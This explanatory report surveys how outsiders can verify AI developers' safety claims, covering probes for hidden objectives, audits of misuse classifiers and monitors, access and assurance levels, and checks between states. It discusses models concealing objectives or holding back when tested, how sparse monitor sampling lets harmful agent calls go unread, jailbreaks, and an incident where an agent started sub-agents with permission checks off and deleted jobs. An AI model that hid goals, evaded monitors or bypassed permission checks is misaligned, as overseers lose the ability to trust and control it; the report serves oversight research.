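The problem is worst for the claim that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues while appearing to serve its developer's. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests, which observe only a model's output, cannot verify this claim however well designed they are. A model that conceals its objective during every test produces the same results as a model that has none. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a capability is present or to measure bias. Drawing on a review of 21 governance instruments, they object that policymakers increasingly rely on such tests to support claims that something is absent.

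They propose adding evidence from the model's internals. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) to detect features such as deception. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They also cite a contest to find an objective that researchers had planted in a model. Teams with interpretability tools clearly beat a team that had no access to the data, but the difference in access makes it unclear how much the tools contributed.

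The probe's error rate would also be a problem in practice. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would flag it along with about 100 honest answers, and someone would have to examine them all.

Under the proposal, a developer would back a claim with three kinds of internal evidence: a probe, an experiment that alters part of the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would reproduce this evidence on secure hardware. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller versions of the experiment are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet practical on the largest models. Their argument covers more kinds of claims than their pilot, which accepts only those that a verifier can decide on a fresh set of examples, such as that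 the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The pilot therefore excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective.

One objection Seth and Sankarapu raise to their own argument is that good behavioural tests may be sufficient when they form part of a safety case, as they do in aviation. DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro is somewhat similar. It rests on the model lacking certain abilities, which tests can address, although a model that recognised the tests might hold back. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this approach works in aviation because engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that tests of an AI system show only how it behaves in the test environment.

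Another objection is that interpretability is too immature. Some prominent methods have done worse than simple probes, or no better than random baselines, on practical tasks. Seth and Sankarapu largely concede this, so they want a voluntary pilot instead of a legal requirement. They think the strongest objection is that internal evidence could create the same false confidence while looking more scientific, since a probe can give repeatable results without having found the part of the model that matters. They would therefore require the three kinds of evidence to agree. If a pilot still fails, they say, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

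Seth and Sankarapu's logical point about behavioural tests seems right, but it also applies to internal evidence, because a probe that finds no deception doesn't prove there is none. It may be harder for a model to fool both a probe and a behavioural test than either alone. That is a good reason to want both, but passing both still wouldn't prove that deception is absent. Seth and Sankarapu work at Lexsi Labs, an interpretability company that could benefit if regulators asked for internal evidence. They say they would change their minds if, for example, evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release through behavioural tests alone.

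### What outside testers have managed

Outside bodies can already check some capability claims well. ARC Prize used its own games to test GPT-6 Astra, with a baseline from about 500 members of the public and testing software that anyone can inspect. It also published the cost of each run. ARC Prize concluded that Astra plays these games extremely well, but does not claim that this makes Astra a general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

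METR went further and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Because METR didn't trust its own time-horizon figures, it based the judgement on other test scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which gave it no reason to think the model was far ahead of others. This is a reasonable way to judge that a capability is absent, which nobody can prove, but it depends partly on the developer's numbers.

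OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change any of its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Ordinary testing before release can't distinguish a model that has learned this from a well-behaved one, and METR thinks telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

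## Checking claims about safeguards

A tester with access to a model can look for a capability directly. Safeguards are harder to examine because most of them are measures the company takes around the model, such as running software that reads each request, following up on alerts, or restricting who may copy the weights. Most of the evidence is therefore inside the company. A short statement such as "we block requests for help with biological weapons" also contains at least four claims that need different evidence.

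| Question | Evidence that helps answer it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safeguard exist? | Design documents, code, configuration files | Whether anyone switched it on |
| Does it run in the deployed product? | Logs, samples of real traffic, test queries to the live product | Whether it stops anybody |
| Does it work against a stated attacker? | Independent attempts to defeat it, with the testers' skill, access and hours | How it fares against better attackers |
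| Does it keep working? | Monitoring, and repeat tests after each update | What has happened since the last test |

Anthropic's safeguard against biological weapons is a useful case because the company has published a lot about it, including a failure that lasted eleven months.

### Whether the classifier exists and runs

The safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that read what users send to Anthropic's Claude models and what the models answer, and block content they classify as dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as part of ASL-3, the company's standard for preventing misuse and protecting model weights. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under the standard. In a summary of its plan, Anthropic lists classifiers that work in real time, more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards, and an exemption for some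 users. Anthropic therefore did not claim that the classifiers cover everyone, and an assessor who recorded the claim as "runs on all traffic" would be checking the wrong claim.

An auditor could confirm that the classifiers exist by reading the code and the configuration that sets where they apply. The public has to rely on Anthropic's description. Anthropic also cites a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate is some evidence of orderly procedures, but it doesn't show that a particular classifier is running.

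The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests.

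Most ordinary checks would have missed this. The classifiers existed, so a review of the design documents would have found nothing wrong. A customer who sent a test query to the public product would presumably have seen it blocked. The logs could have misled even an auditor, because they would also show no flagged requests if nobody had asked for anything dangerous. Catching the fault required sending a known bad request through the contractors' platform to see whether an alert arrived, or comparing the number of exchanges the classifiers had processed with the number the models had answered.

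Both checks require a complete list of the ways people can access a model. Anthropic did not consider the contractors' platforms in its previous risk report, published in February 2026. It has since changed its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

After finding the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful might have had both harmless and harmful uses. This is somewhat reassuring, but finding out what Sonnet 5 missed would also require reading a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind that it didn't know about were now more likely.

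Some safeguards run on only part of the traffic by design. Anthropic monitors how its own staff and systems use Claude, and rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, lists the rates. One monitor reads 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. The claim "We monitor internal use" is true at either rate. If a monitor picks one call in 500 at random, an agent that makes ten harmful calls has about a 2% chance of having any of them read. The agent would have to make nearly 350 harmful calls before that chance reached 50%.

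Monitoring missed other activity entirely. In one case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and old instructions led it to start further agents with their permission checks off. Anthropic discovered this when one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

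Incidents in 2026 also showed that companies had misconfigured some of the isolation meant to keep models off the internet during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has asked outside testers to commit to a set of best practices. US Representative Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unexpected network traffic from those tests before late July. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

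### Whether it stops a determined attacker

No safeguard works against everyone, so a claim that one works needs to say whom it works against. Anthropic says its ASL-3 deployment standard is aimed mainly at people with relatively modest resources and expertise who want chemical or biological weapons. The company worries most about what it calls universal jailbreaks, techniques that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a field despite the safeguards. The claim to test is therefore that such people won't find a universal jailbreak.

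The share of test prompts that a classifier blocks is weak evidence of whether it will stop a persistent attacker. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of a set of 2,000 prompts. If attackers drew their prompts at random from a similar pool, each attempt would have a 5% chance of getting through, and someone who made 14 attempts would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attackers see what the filter refuses, change their approach and keep whatever works, rather than drawing prompts at random. If an attacker finds a technique that gets through every time, the filter blocks none of that attacker's prompts, while its score on the 2,000 prompts stays at 95%. Even a perfect score would prove little, because any statistical bound based on it covers only prompts like those in the set.

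A block rate can also make a safeguard look weaker than it is. An attacker who fails 50 times leaves 50 records, and the company may close the account before the 51st attempt. On the other hand, some harmful projects consist of requests that each look innocent. According to rud.is, this is one reason Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, to look for patterns across many requests. A test that scores prompts one at a time would not measure the effect of closing accounts or detect harm spread across several requests.

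The better evidence is a serious attempt to defeat the safeguard, with a record of who tried, for how long and with what access. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, separates checks that confirm a developer's own assessment from checks that use the assessor's own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Confirming the 95% figure shows that the developer counted correctly, but only the second kind of check can test the safeguard against an adaptive attacker.

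METR carried out such a check on Anthropic's internal monitoring in February and March 2026. According to rud.is, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The test did not cover the biological classifiers, but the result is informative because the effort is known. If the tester had found nothing, the result would have supported only the claim that one skilled person found no new vulnerabilities in three weeks.

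Claims about safeguards are also easier to check if the developer says in advance what would count as a successful attack. Anthropic has done this for distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. It counts an attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the copy gets noticeably better at high-risk tasks. The company tested its defences by training models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced the improvement on coding and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade them. An outside team with the same transcripts could repeat the experiment and dispute the result.

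### Whether it keeps working

Test results go out of date. Anthropic says it regularly updates its detection methods, including its classifiers, in response to how people use its models. This claim is about activity and would remain true even if an update made the classifiers worse at detecting something they used to catch. To show that the protection has lasted, the company would have to repeat the old tests after each update and add new ones for techniques that attackers have found since.

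A new model can change the result even if the classifiers stay the same, because requests that get past them may now receive a more useful answer. Launches can also introduce faults. Soon after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, a bug weakened one of the defences against distillation for a few days on one of the routes customers use to access the model.

Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, which is frequent by industry standards. The report published on 14 August 2026 covered events up to 15 July. The February report came out while the contractors' platforms had no classifiers, but did not mention their absence. An automatic alarm that goes off when a classifier stops reading traffic would reveal the failure much sooner than a report can, though outsiders would still need somebody to tell them that the alarm exists and works.

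### Whether the tested model is the one people use

All this assumes that the system a tester examined is the system customers get. An outsider usually can't confirm that, because testers and customers both send text to a company's servers and receive text back, and the company decides what runs on those servers.

A product may use more than one model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower one for harder problems, and a router that chooses between them for each request. OpenAI keeps training the router on how people use the product, and customers who reach their usage limit get smaller versions of both models. "GPT-5 refuses this request" could be true of one of these models and false of another. Two products can also share one model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 comes with broader blocking classifiers, so a test of one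 could mislead people about the other.

Companies can also change a model without telling anyone. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, cite a measurement showing that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months. OpenAI had published no log of changes, and users could not go back to the earlier version.

If the developer of ordinary software publishes the source code and build instructions, anyone can check such claims by rebuilding the program and comparing the result with the distributed copy, bit for bit. People compare large files by their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes if even one bit of the file does.

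Nobody can check how a trained model was made by rebuilding it and comparing hashes, because training involves random steps and the same code and data will produce somewhat different weights each time. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a matching hash therefore doesn't show whether the developer made the model the way it describes. Reading the weights doesn't help either, because nobody can infer a model's behaviour from them the way a programmer can follow source code. A matching hash does show that two files are identical, which is useful to an auditor who can compute it for both the tested file and the one on the company's servers.

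Three tools could extend this to people who can't enter the data centre, but each leaves something out.

- A signed record can show that a particular organisation vouched for a statement, such as "we tested the model with this hash", and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the statement was true.
- Secure hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, can report which program and weights it has loaded. The user has to trust the maker of the chip, and learns nothing about requests that the company sends to other machines.
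- A cryptographic proof of inference can show that a given answer came from a given model. With a "zero-knowledge" proof, the company can do this without revealing the weights. But the proof covers only the computation it describes. If that leaves out the classifier, the user doesn't know whether the classifier ran.

Project VAIL's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, an introduction to these methods, says that tools for verifying a model's answers are more usable today than tools for verifying its training, because answering takes much less computation. All of these tools need the provider's cooperation. Even a perfect proof of a model's identity would show only that customers get the model that somebody tested, which is of little use if the test was poor.

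Without such tools, an outsider can ask the tested model and the public one the same questions and compare the answers. The comparison takes many questions because models don't always answer a question the same way twice, and it would probably miss a change that affects only rare requests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's test may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the procedure, both of which are often hard to get.

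### Security for model weights

The hardest safeguard claims to check concern the theft of model weights. "Nobody has stolen our weights" is an absence claim, and a thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place. The evidence for the claim comes from the systems that a thief would have broken into. Logs can show the thefts that the company detected, but an intruder skilled enough to take the weights may also be able to alter the logs.

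Outsiders can test a misuse classifier by trying to get past it, but few companies would let strangers try to steal their model weights. Publishing details of how the weights are protected may also help an attacker. Stating that two people must approve any access to the weights does little harm, but listing the exceptions to that rule would help a thief decide where to start.

According to rud.is, an appendix to Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the network, approval by two people, hardware security keys and central monitoring. Six of the ten have caveats that Anthropic has blacked out, and it doesn't identify which six. A reader with no other information should therefore assume a 60% chance that any given control has an undisclosed caveat, so the public can verify that Anthropic claims ten controls but can't fully rely on any of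 them.

An auditor inside the company could do much better. For example, a limit on outgoing data protects model weights because they are large and would take a long time to copy out. With an invented limit of 10 megabits per second and an invented file size of one terabyte, the transfer would take about nine days, long enough for somebody to notice. A company would have good reason not to publish the real figures, but an auditor could send a dummy file and time the transfer. This would test one claim on the list that the company had only asserted, though it wouldn't show that the weights are safe.

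Security claims depend on the attacker as much as claims about the classifiers do. ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It does not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no leading developer, itself included, can currently stop such states. This admission is easy to believe because the company gains little by making it.

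The scope of the standard has also changed. According to Anthropic's change log, the company amended a footnote in May 2025, the month it activated the standard, to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A company could therefore meet the new version but not the old one, and describe meeting either in the same words. An assessor has to record which version a claim refers to. The assessor also has to ask how many people count as sophisticated insiders, because an outsider can't easily guess the number.

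One compromise is to let an outside reviewer see what the public can't. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and METR's published review covers both the redactions and the argument. Readers still can't check the hidden passages, but they have the word of an outside reviewer who has read them. This could also work for claims about weight security if the reviewer had the right expertise and could protect the details, since the reviewer's copy would be worth stealing.

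### What outside reviewers took on trust

Even reviewers with private access have had to accept many of the developer's claims without verifying them. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

For METR's later assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. OpenAI also said that it did not rely on the model for critical safety functions, and that the model could not perform security-critical work without some human oversight. METR published a summary of these statements and wrote that it had assumed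 they were true without independently verifying them.

Some of these assurances are easier to check than others. An auditor could use access records to check whether people oversee the model's security work. Training records might show whether OpenAI had suppressed a capability. But an auditor would have to question the whole staff, and trust their answers, to establish that nobody at the company knows of contrary evidence. METR's conclusion depends on these assurances because a model with suppressed abilities would score lower in METR's tests than it could when used by others. Written assurances still have some value because they commit the company to a specific statement that an employee or a later leak could contradict.

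METR has since reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports using non-public material. In March 2026, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments (METR, 2026). Its confidence rested partly on public evidence, since it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

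METR was more critical of the section on whether Anthropic's models could automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its view that the risk was very low. In May, METR (2026) published both the original review and a version updated to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An appendix describes how the two versions differ.

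METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the widest review so far, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies provided their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored them. They had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could leave without the public learning of it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. Companies could also remove their private information from the report, and METR noted only the removals it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR does not present the exercise as robust accountability. It says that it depends on good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

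When Anthropic's August 2026 report came out, nobody outside the company had been asked to review it. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing Anthropic, can request an external review but had not done so. Anthropic did give its own Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for blacking out an entire incident that it could have described in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but the public can't assess either one without the internal record.

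## Choosing the access and the level of assurance

Once an assessor knows what would prove a claim false, they must work out what access the check needs. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses a given question, but checking whether a filter read every request last month requires the company's logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides access into four kinds. The claims in the last column are illustrations.

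| Access | What the assessor can see or use | A claim it makes checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to the assessor's own inputs | The product refuses at least 95% of a named set of prompts |
| Grey-box | Also some of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gave to possible words | The model's reasoning never mentioned being tested |
| White-box | Also the weights, the architecture and all the activations | The weights on the company's servers are the ones that testers examined |
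| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, internal documents, versions without safeguards, and the means to retrain the model | The filter ran on all traffic last month |

Each of the first three includes the one before it, but outside-the-box access is separate. An assessor with white-box access to Claude's weights and nothing else could not have discovered the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, because it came from a setting outside the model. An assessor can learn little from logs about what a model could do if its safeguards failed. Finding that out requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

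Even black-box access is often limited and unreliable. According to Brundage and colleagues, providers have switched to weaker versions of a model when their servers were overloaded, or updated a model halfway through an evaluation, without telling the evaluators. Evaluators have also run into very low limits on requests, and faults that appear only after hours of testing. They have rarely had access more than a few weeks before a launch. As of January 2026, they had rarely, if ever, received training data, access to a model's internals or even basic documents about its training.

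### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu compare the access that laws and other governance instruments seem to assume with the access that independent assessors have, and call the difference the audit gap. For each instrument, they rate the access that its accepted evidence assumes (A) and the access that independent assessors can currently get (V). Both ratings use a scale that runs from behavioural (black-box) through outside-the-box, grey-box and white-box to state-embedded, where a government uses its own legal powers. They code an instrument green if V is at least as high as A, amber if V is lower but secure, contractually limited access could close the gap, and red if closing the gap would take access that no independent assessors have at scale.

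For every instrument, they set V at the highest level that outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, routinely obtained under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. One-off arrangements don't count. Of the 21 instruments in their table, 16 are amber, three are red, one is part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour.

Only Singapore's AI Verify is rated partly green. A company runs a set of software tests and fills in a questionnaire about its governance. The tests cover properties such as bias and robustness to specified inputs, which an outsider can measure by querying the system. The amber part of the rating covers hidden objectives and deception, which the tests don't measure.

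California's SB 53 is red. It requires developers of the most capable models to publish reports on how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days, and it accepts the developer's own account as evidence. Seth and Sankarapu argue that such a report means little unless the developer can show, for example, that its model gives no serious help with weapons and won't escape human control. An outsider can't confirm this from test results and documents. The colour describes how well anyone can check the claims, so a developer can comply fully with the law despite the red rating.

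Seth and Sankarapu rate Article 55 of the EU's AI Act amber. The article requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. Seth and Sankarapu code the evidence as behavioural tests plus documents, and think secure access could at least partly close the gap. Their appendix explains the Californian and Singaporean codings step by step, but not the one for Article 55.

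The Californian and European rows have the same access code, behavioural plus outside-the-box. V follows one rule, so by definition the rows should also have the same colour, but they don't. The difference seems to come from a judgement about what it would take to prove each law's claims. A chart in the same paper places SB 53 higher on the scale, at grey-box access and beyond, because of its claims about catastrophic capabilities. The access needed to prove a law's claims may be more useful to measure, but it isn't the access assumed by the evidence California accepts. An assessor who borrows the method should record the two separately.

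The scale could also cause confusion because papers use "outside-the-box" differently. Seth and Sankarapu use it for reviewing documents such as system cards, and rank it just above behavioural access. Brundage and colleagues use it for logs, source code and the ability to retrain a model, some of which are among the things companies guard most closely. One assessor could write "outside-the-box" to mean a public PDF and another to mean a company's private code, so it is safer to list the actual materials.

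Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that their coding is partly normative, since setting V involves deciding what an assessor ought to be able to get. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text, namely the three above and China's interim rules on generative AI. For the rest they relied on secondary sources and official summaries. They report no second coder, and so no measure of agreement, but they explain each code in a supplementary file and invite others to repeat the work. They also refer to four red rows in the text, while the table has three, apparently because they counted California's vetoed SB 1047 twice.

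Recoding the five most debatable amber rows didn't change the main finding that no instrument is green for every claim it covers. That finding is fairly safe because it rests on the argument that behavioural tests can't establish the absence of hidden properties. The colour of any single row is much less certain, and some colours may already be out of date. METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 went beyond ordinary queries, and if such access became routine, V would rise.

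A further objection is that the gap is partly deliberate. Regulators in many fields require procedures such as documented tests and incident reports because nobody can verify the outcome with certainty. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for ordinary claims. They object only when a law's wording implies that the paperwork has established, for example, that an AI system has no hidden objective.

### How much confidence an audit deserves

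Even with the same access, an auditor who has a year and doesn't trust the company can reach much more reliable conclusions than one who has three weeks and trusts it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

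| Level | Time and access | Treatment of possible deception | What a favourable conclusion means | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, the model's reasoning, some internal information | The auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value | The auditor found no glaring problem in one system | $300,000 to $600,000 |
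| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, interviews across the company | The auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | The company did what it said in the areas the auditor sampled | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, and the right to examine any system or decision | The auditor can catch most concealment, but not sabotaged monitoring or large-scale collusion | The conclusion is very likely true of the company as a whole | Several million dollars a year |
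| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records | The auditor assumes that the company may be trying hard to cheat | The conclusion holds even against a well-resourced cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are loose estimates, which Brundage and colleagues give "with very high uncertainty".

The higher levels are meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, where an audit is right about the part it examined but misleading about the company. For example, an audit of Anthropic's public product alone would have missed the gap on its contractors' platforms. The same error can happen when a company changes its settings after the audit, when components that are safe separately become dangerous together, or when a company defends its public product well but stores its model weights carelessly.

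METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like an AAL-1 audit, since it relied partly on OpenAI's own statements and test scores. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the model it examined was the one customers were using, and interview staff to find out whether people follow the written rules. For example, if a company says that nobody can release a model without the safety team's approval, an AAL-1 auditor might read the rule, while an AAL-2 auditor would look up who approved the last release and when.

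The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, given investment in common methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but said both dates were uncertain and depended on large investments starting soon.

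However, one grade for a whole audit can mislead about individual claims. AAL-1 is enough for the claim that a model can write a working cyberattack, but even years of white-box access would leave some doubt about whether the model has a hidden objective. It makes more sense to choose the level for each claim, based on how the claim could be false and how much the company would gain by hiding that.

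An auditor can also verify every claim a company makes and still learn little if the company claims only that it thought about safety before a launch. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to compare companies with outside standards too. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. A certificate for version 2 of a product would then expire when the company switched its users to version 3.

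### When the evidence can't be public

Sometimes the evidence for a claim is dangerous. For example, a detailed test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain information that would help somebody make one. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure for papers at the NeurIPS conference.

- **Public.** The authors release the prompts, code, scoring guide and model version, so that anyone can rerun the test. The paper can make its claim at full strength.
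- **Controlled.** A confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and the public gets a summary with reasons for anything withheld. The paper can make a strong claim with stated qualifications.
- **Restricted.** No outsider can examine the material, even in confidence. The authors explain why, and can mention the result only as background.

The tiers are based on the rule that a developer must claim no more than its reviewable evidence can support. Suppose a developer has tested its model for help with nerve agents and won't show the tests to anyone. It could still write that it ran the tests and, by its own account, found nothing alarming, but it couldn't write that the model is below the danger threshold or cite the tests as a reason for releasing it. The claim about the threshold may well be true, but readers couldn't check it.

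Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the controlled tier with the same imaginary model as in their claim inventory, the one that stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 weapons-related prompts. The panel finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope, but publishes several caveats. The software that graded the answers disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200, and the comparison with the threshold didn't account for this. At that rate, about 192 of the 2,400 grades would be in doubt, which could matter a lot if the result was close to the threshold. Nobody had checked whether the model recognised the test. Readers still can't repeat the experiment, but they can see its weaknesses from the caveats.

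The panel's five to seven members would spend a combined 40 to 60 hours on each paper. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months, more than ten times as long, on one document. The panel's approval would probably deserve less confidence than a review of that kind, although a paper may contain only one or two claims that need confidential review.

A developer could avoid the system by publishing somewhere else. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit their most important technical work to NeurIPS because they want the legitimacy of peer review. This only partly answers the objection, because companies make many of their most important safety claims in their own system cards and risk reports. But an assessor can apply the rule to those documents too, by asking who has been able to examine the evidence for each claim and recording the strongest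 statement that the evidence supports.

### Checks between states

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-4 as "treaty-grade" because states might need it to verify an agreement on AI between, say, the United States and China. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how states could check each other's largest AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Each state would declare its large data centres and what it uses them for. An inspector would then have to establish four things:

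- the state used its chips in the way it declared;
- those uses complied with the agreement;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
- the state has no hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues identify six layers of evidence. Three involve hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three involve people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. In principle, each layer could address all four questions.

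A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. The chance of detecting a violation is therefore about the same as the chance for the weakest of the four checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a false declaration, a 90% chance of catching a declared use that breaks the rules, and a 90% chance of noticing undeclared work in a known data centre, but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden one. The average is 75%, but a state that builds a hidden data centre faces only a 30% risk. Improving the other three checks to 99% would make no difference to that state, while improving the search for hidden sites to 60% would double its risk. (This is only approximate. A hidden data centre may cost too much, or the state may spread many small violations across all four areas.)

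The weakest-part rule doesn't apply to the six layers, because any one of them could reveal the hidden data centre. If each had a 30% chance of doing so and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. In practice, the layers may fail together. For example, if everyone working at the site is loyal to the government, neither whistleblowing nor interviews will reveal much.

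States would need relatively little preparation to start using the layers that involve people. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that inspections could expose secrets or concentrate power, which is one reason to limit inspections to very large projects. A state could therefore run a dangerous model on a small number of chips without breaking any rule that these methods reliably check.

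What states can verify also depends on the kind of agreement. Harack and colleagues rated six examples in 2025.

| Agreement | Verifiable if implemented in 2025 | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
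| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computing systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that were already verifiable resemble older ones in other fields. For instance, when states pool money in a joint institution, they can normally see how it spends the money. Five more years of work would do little for an agreement to share chips, because the main difficulty is political. The state that sends the chips has to accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them.

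### Secrecy, cost and independence

Companies have good reason to worry about giving auditors so much access, because anyone who can read the weights or security plans could leak them. Brundage and colleagues point to methods that other industries already use. Auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and the company can divide sensitive material so that no single auditor sees all of it. Before a merger, "clean teams" examine another firm's confidential information but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. These methods seem good enough for most documents and logs.

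They are less reassuring for model weights, because a single leak could be irreversible. Secure hardware could let an auditor run a test without seeing the weights and without showing the company the test. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that learns them could train its model on them, and companies often decline to promise that they won't.

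The cost of an audit looks manageable. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold in Illinois's audit law, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Brundage and colleagues describe a field with a small number of specialist evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies. Vishwarupe and colleagues also concede that qualified reviewers are few and that some have ties to the companies whose work they would examine.

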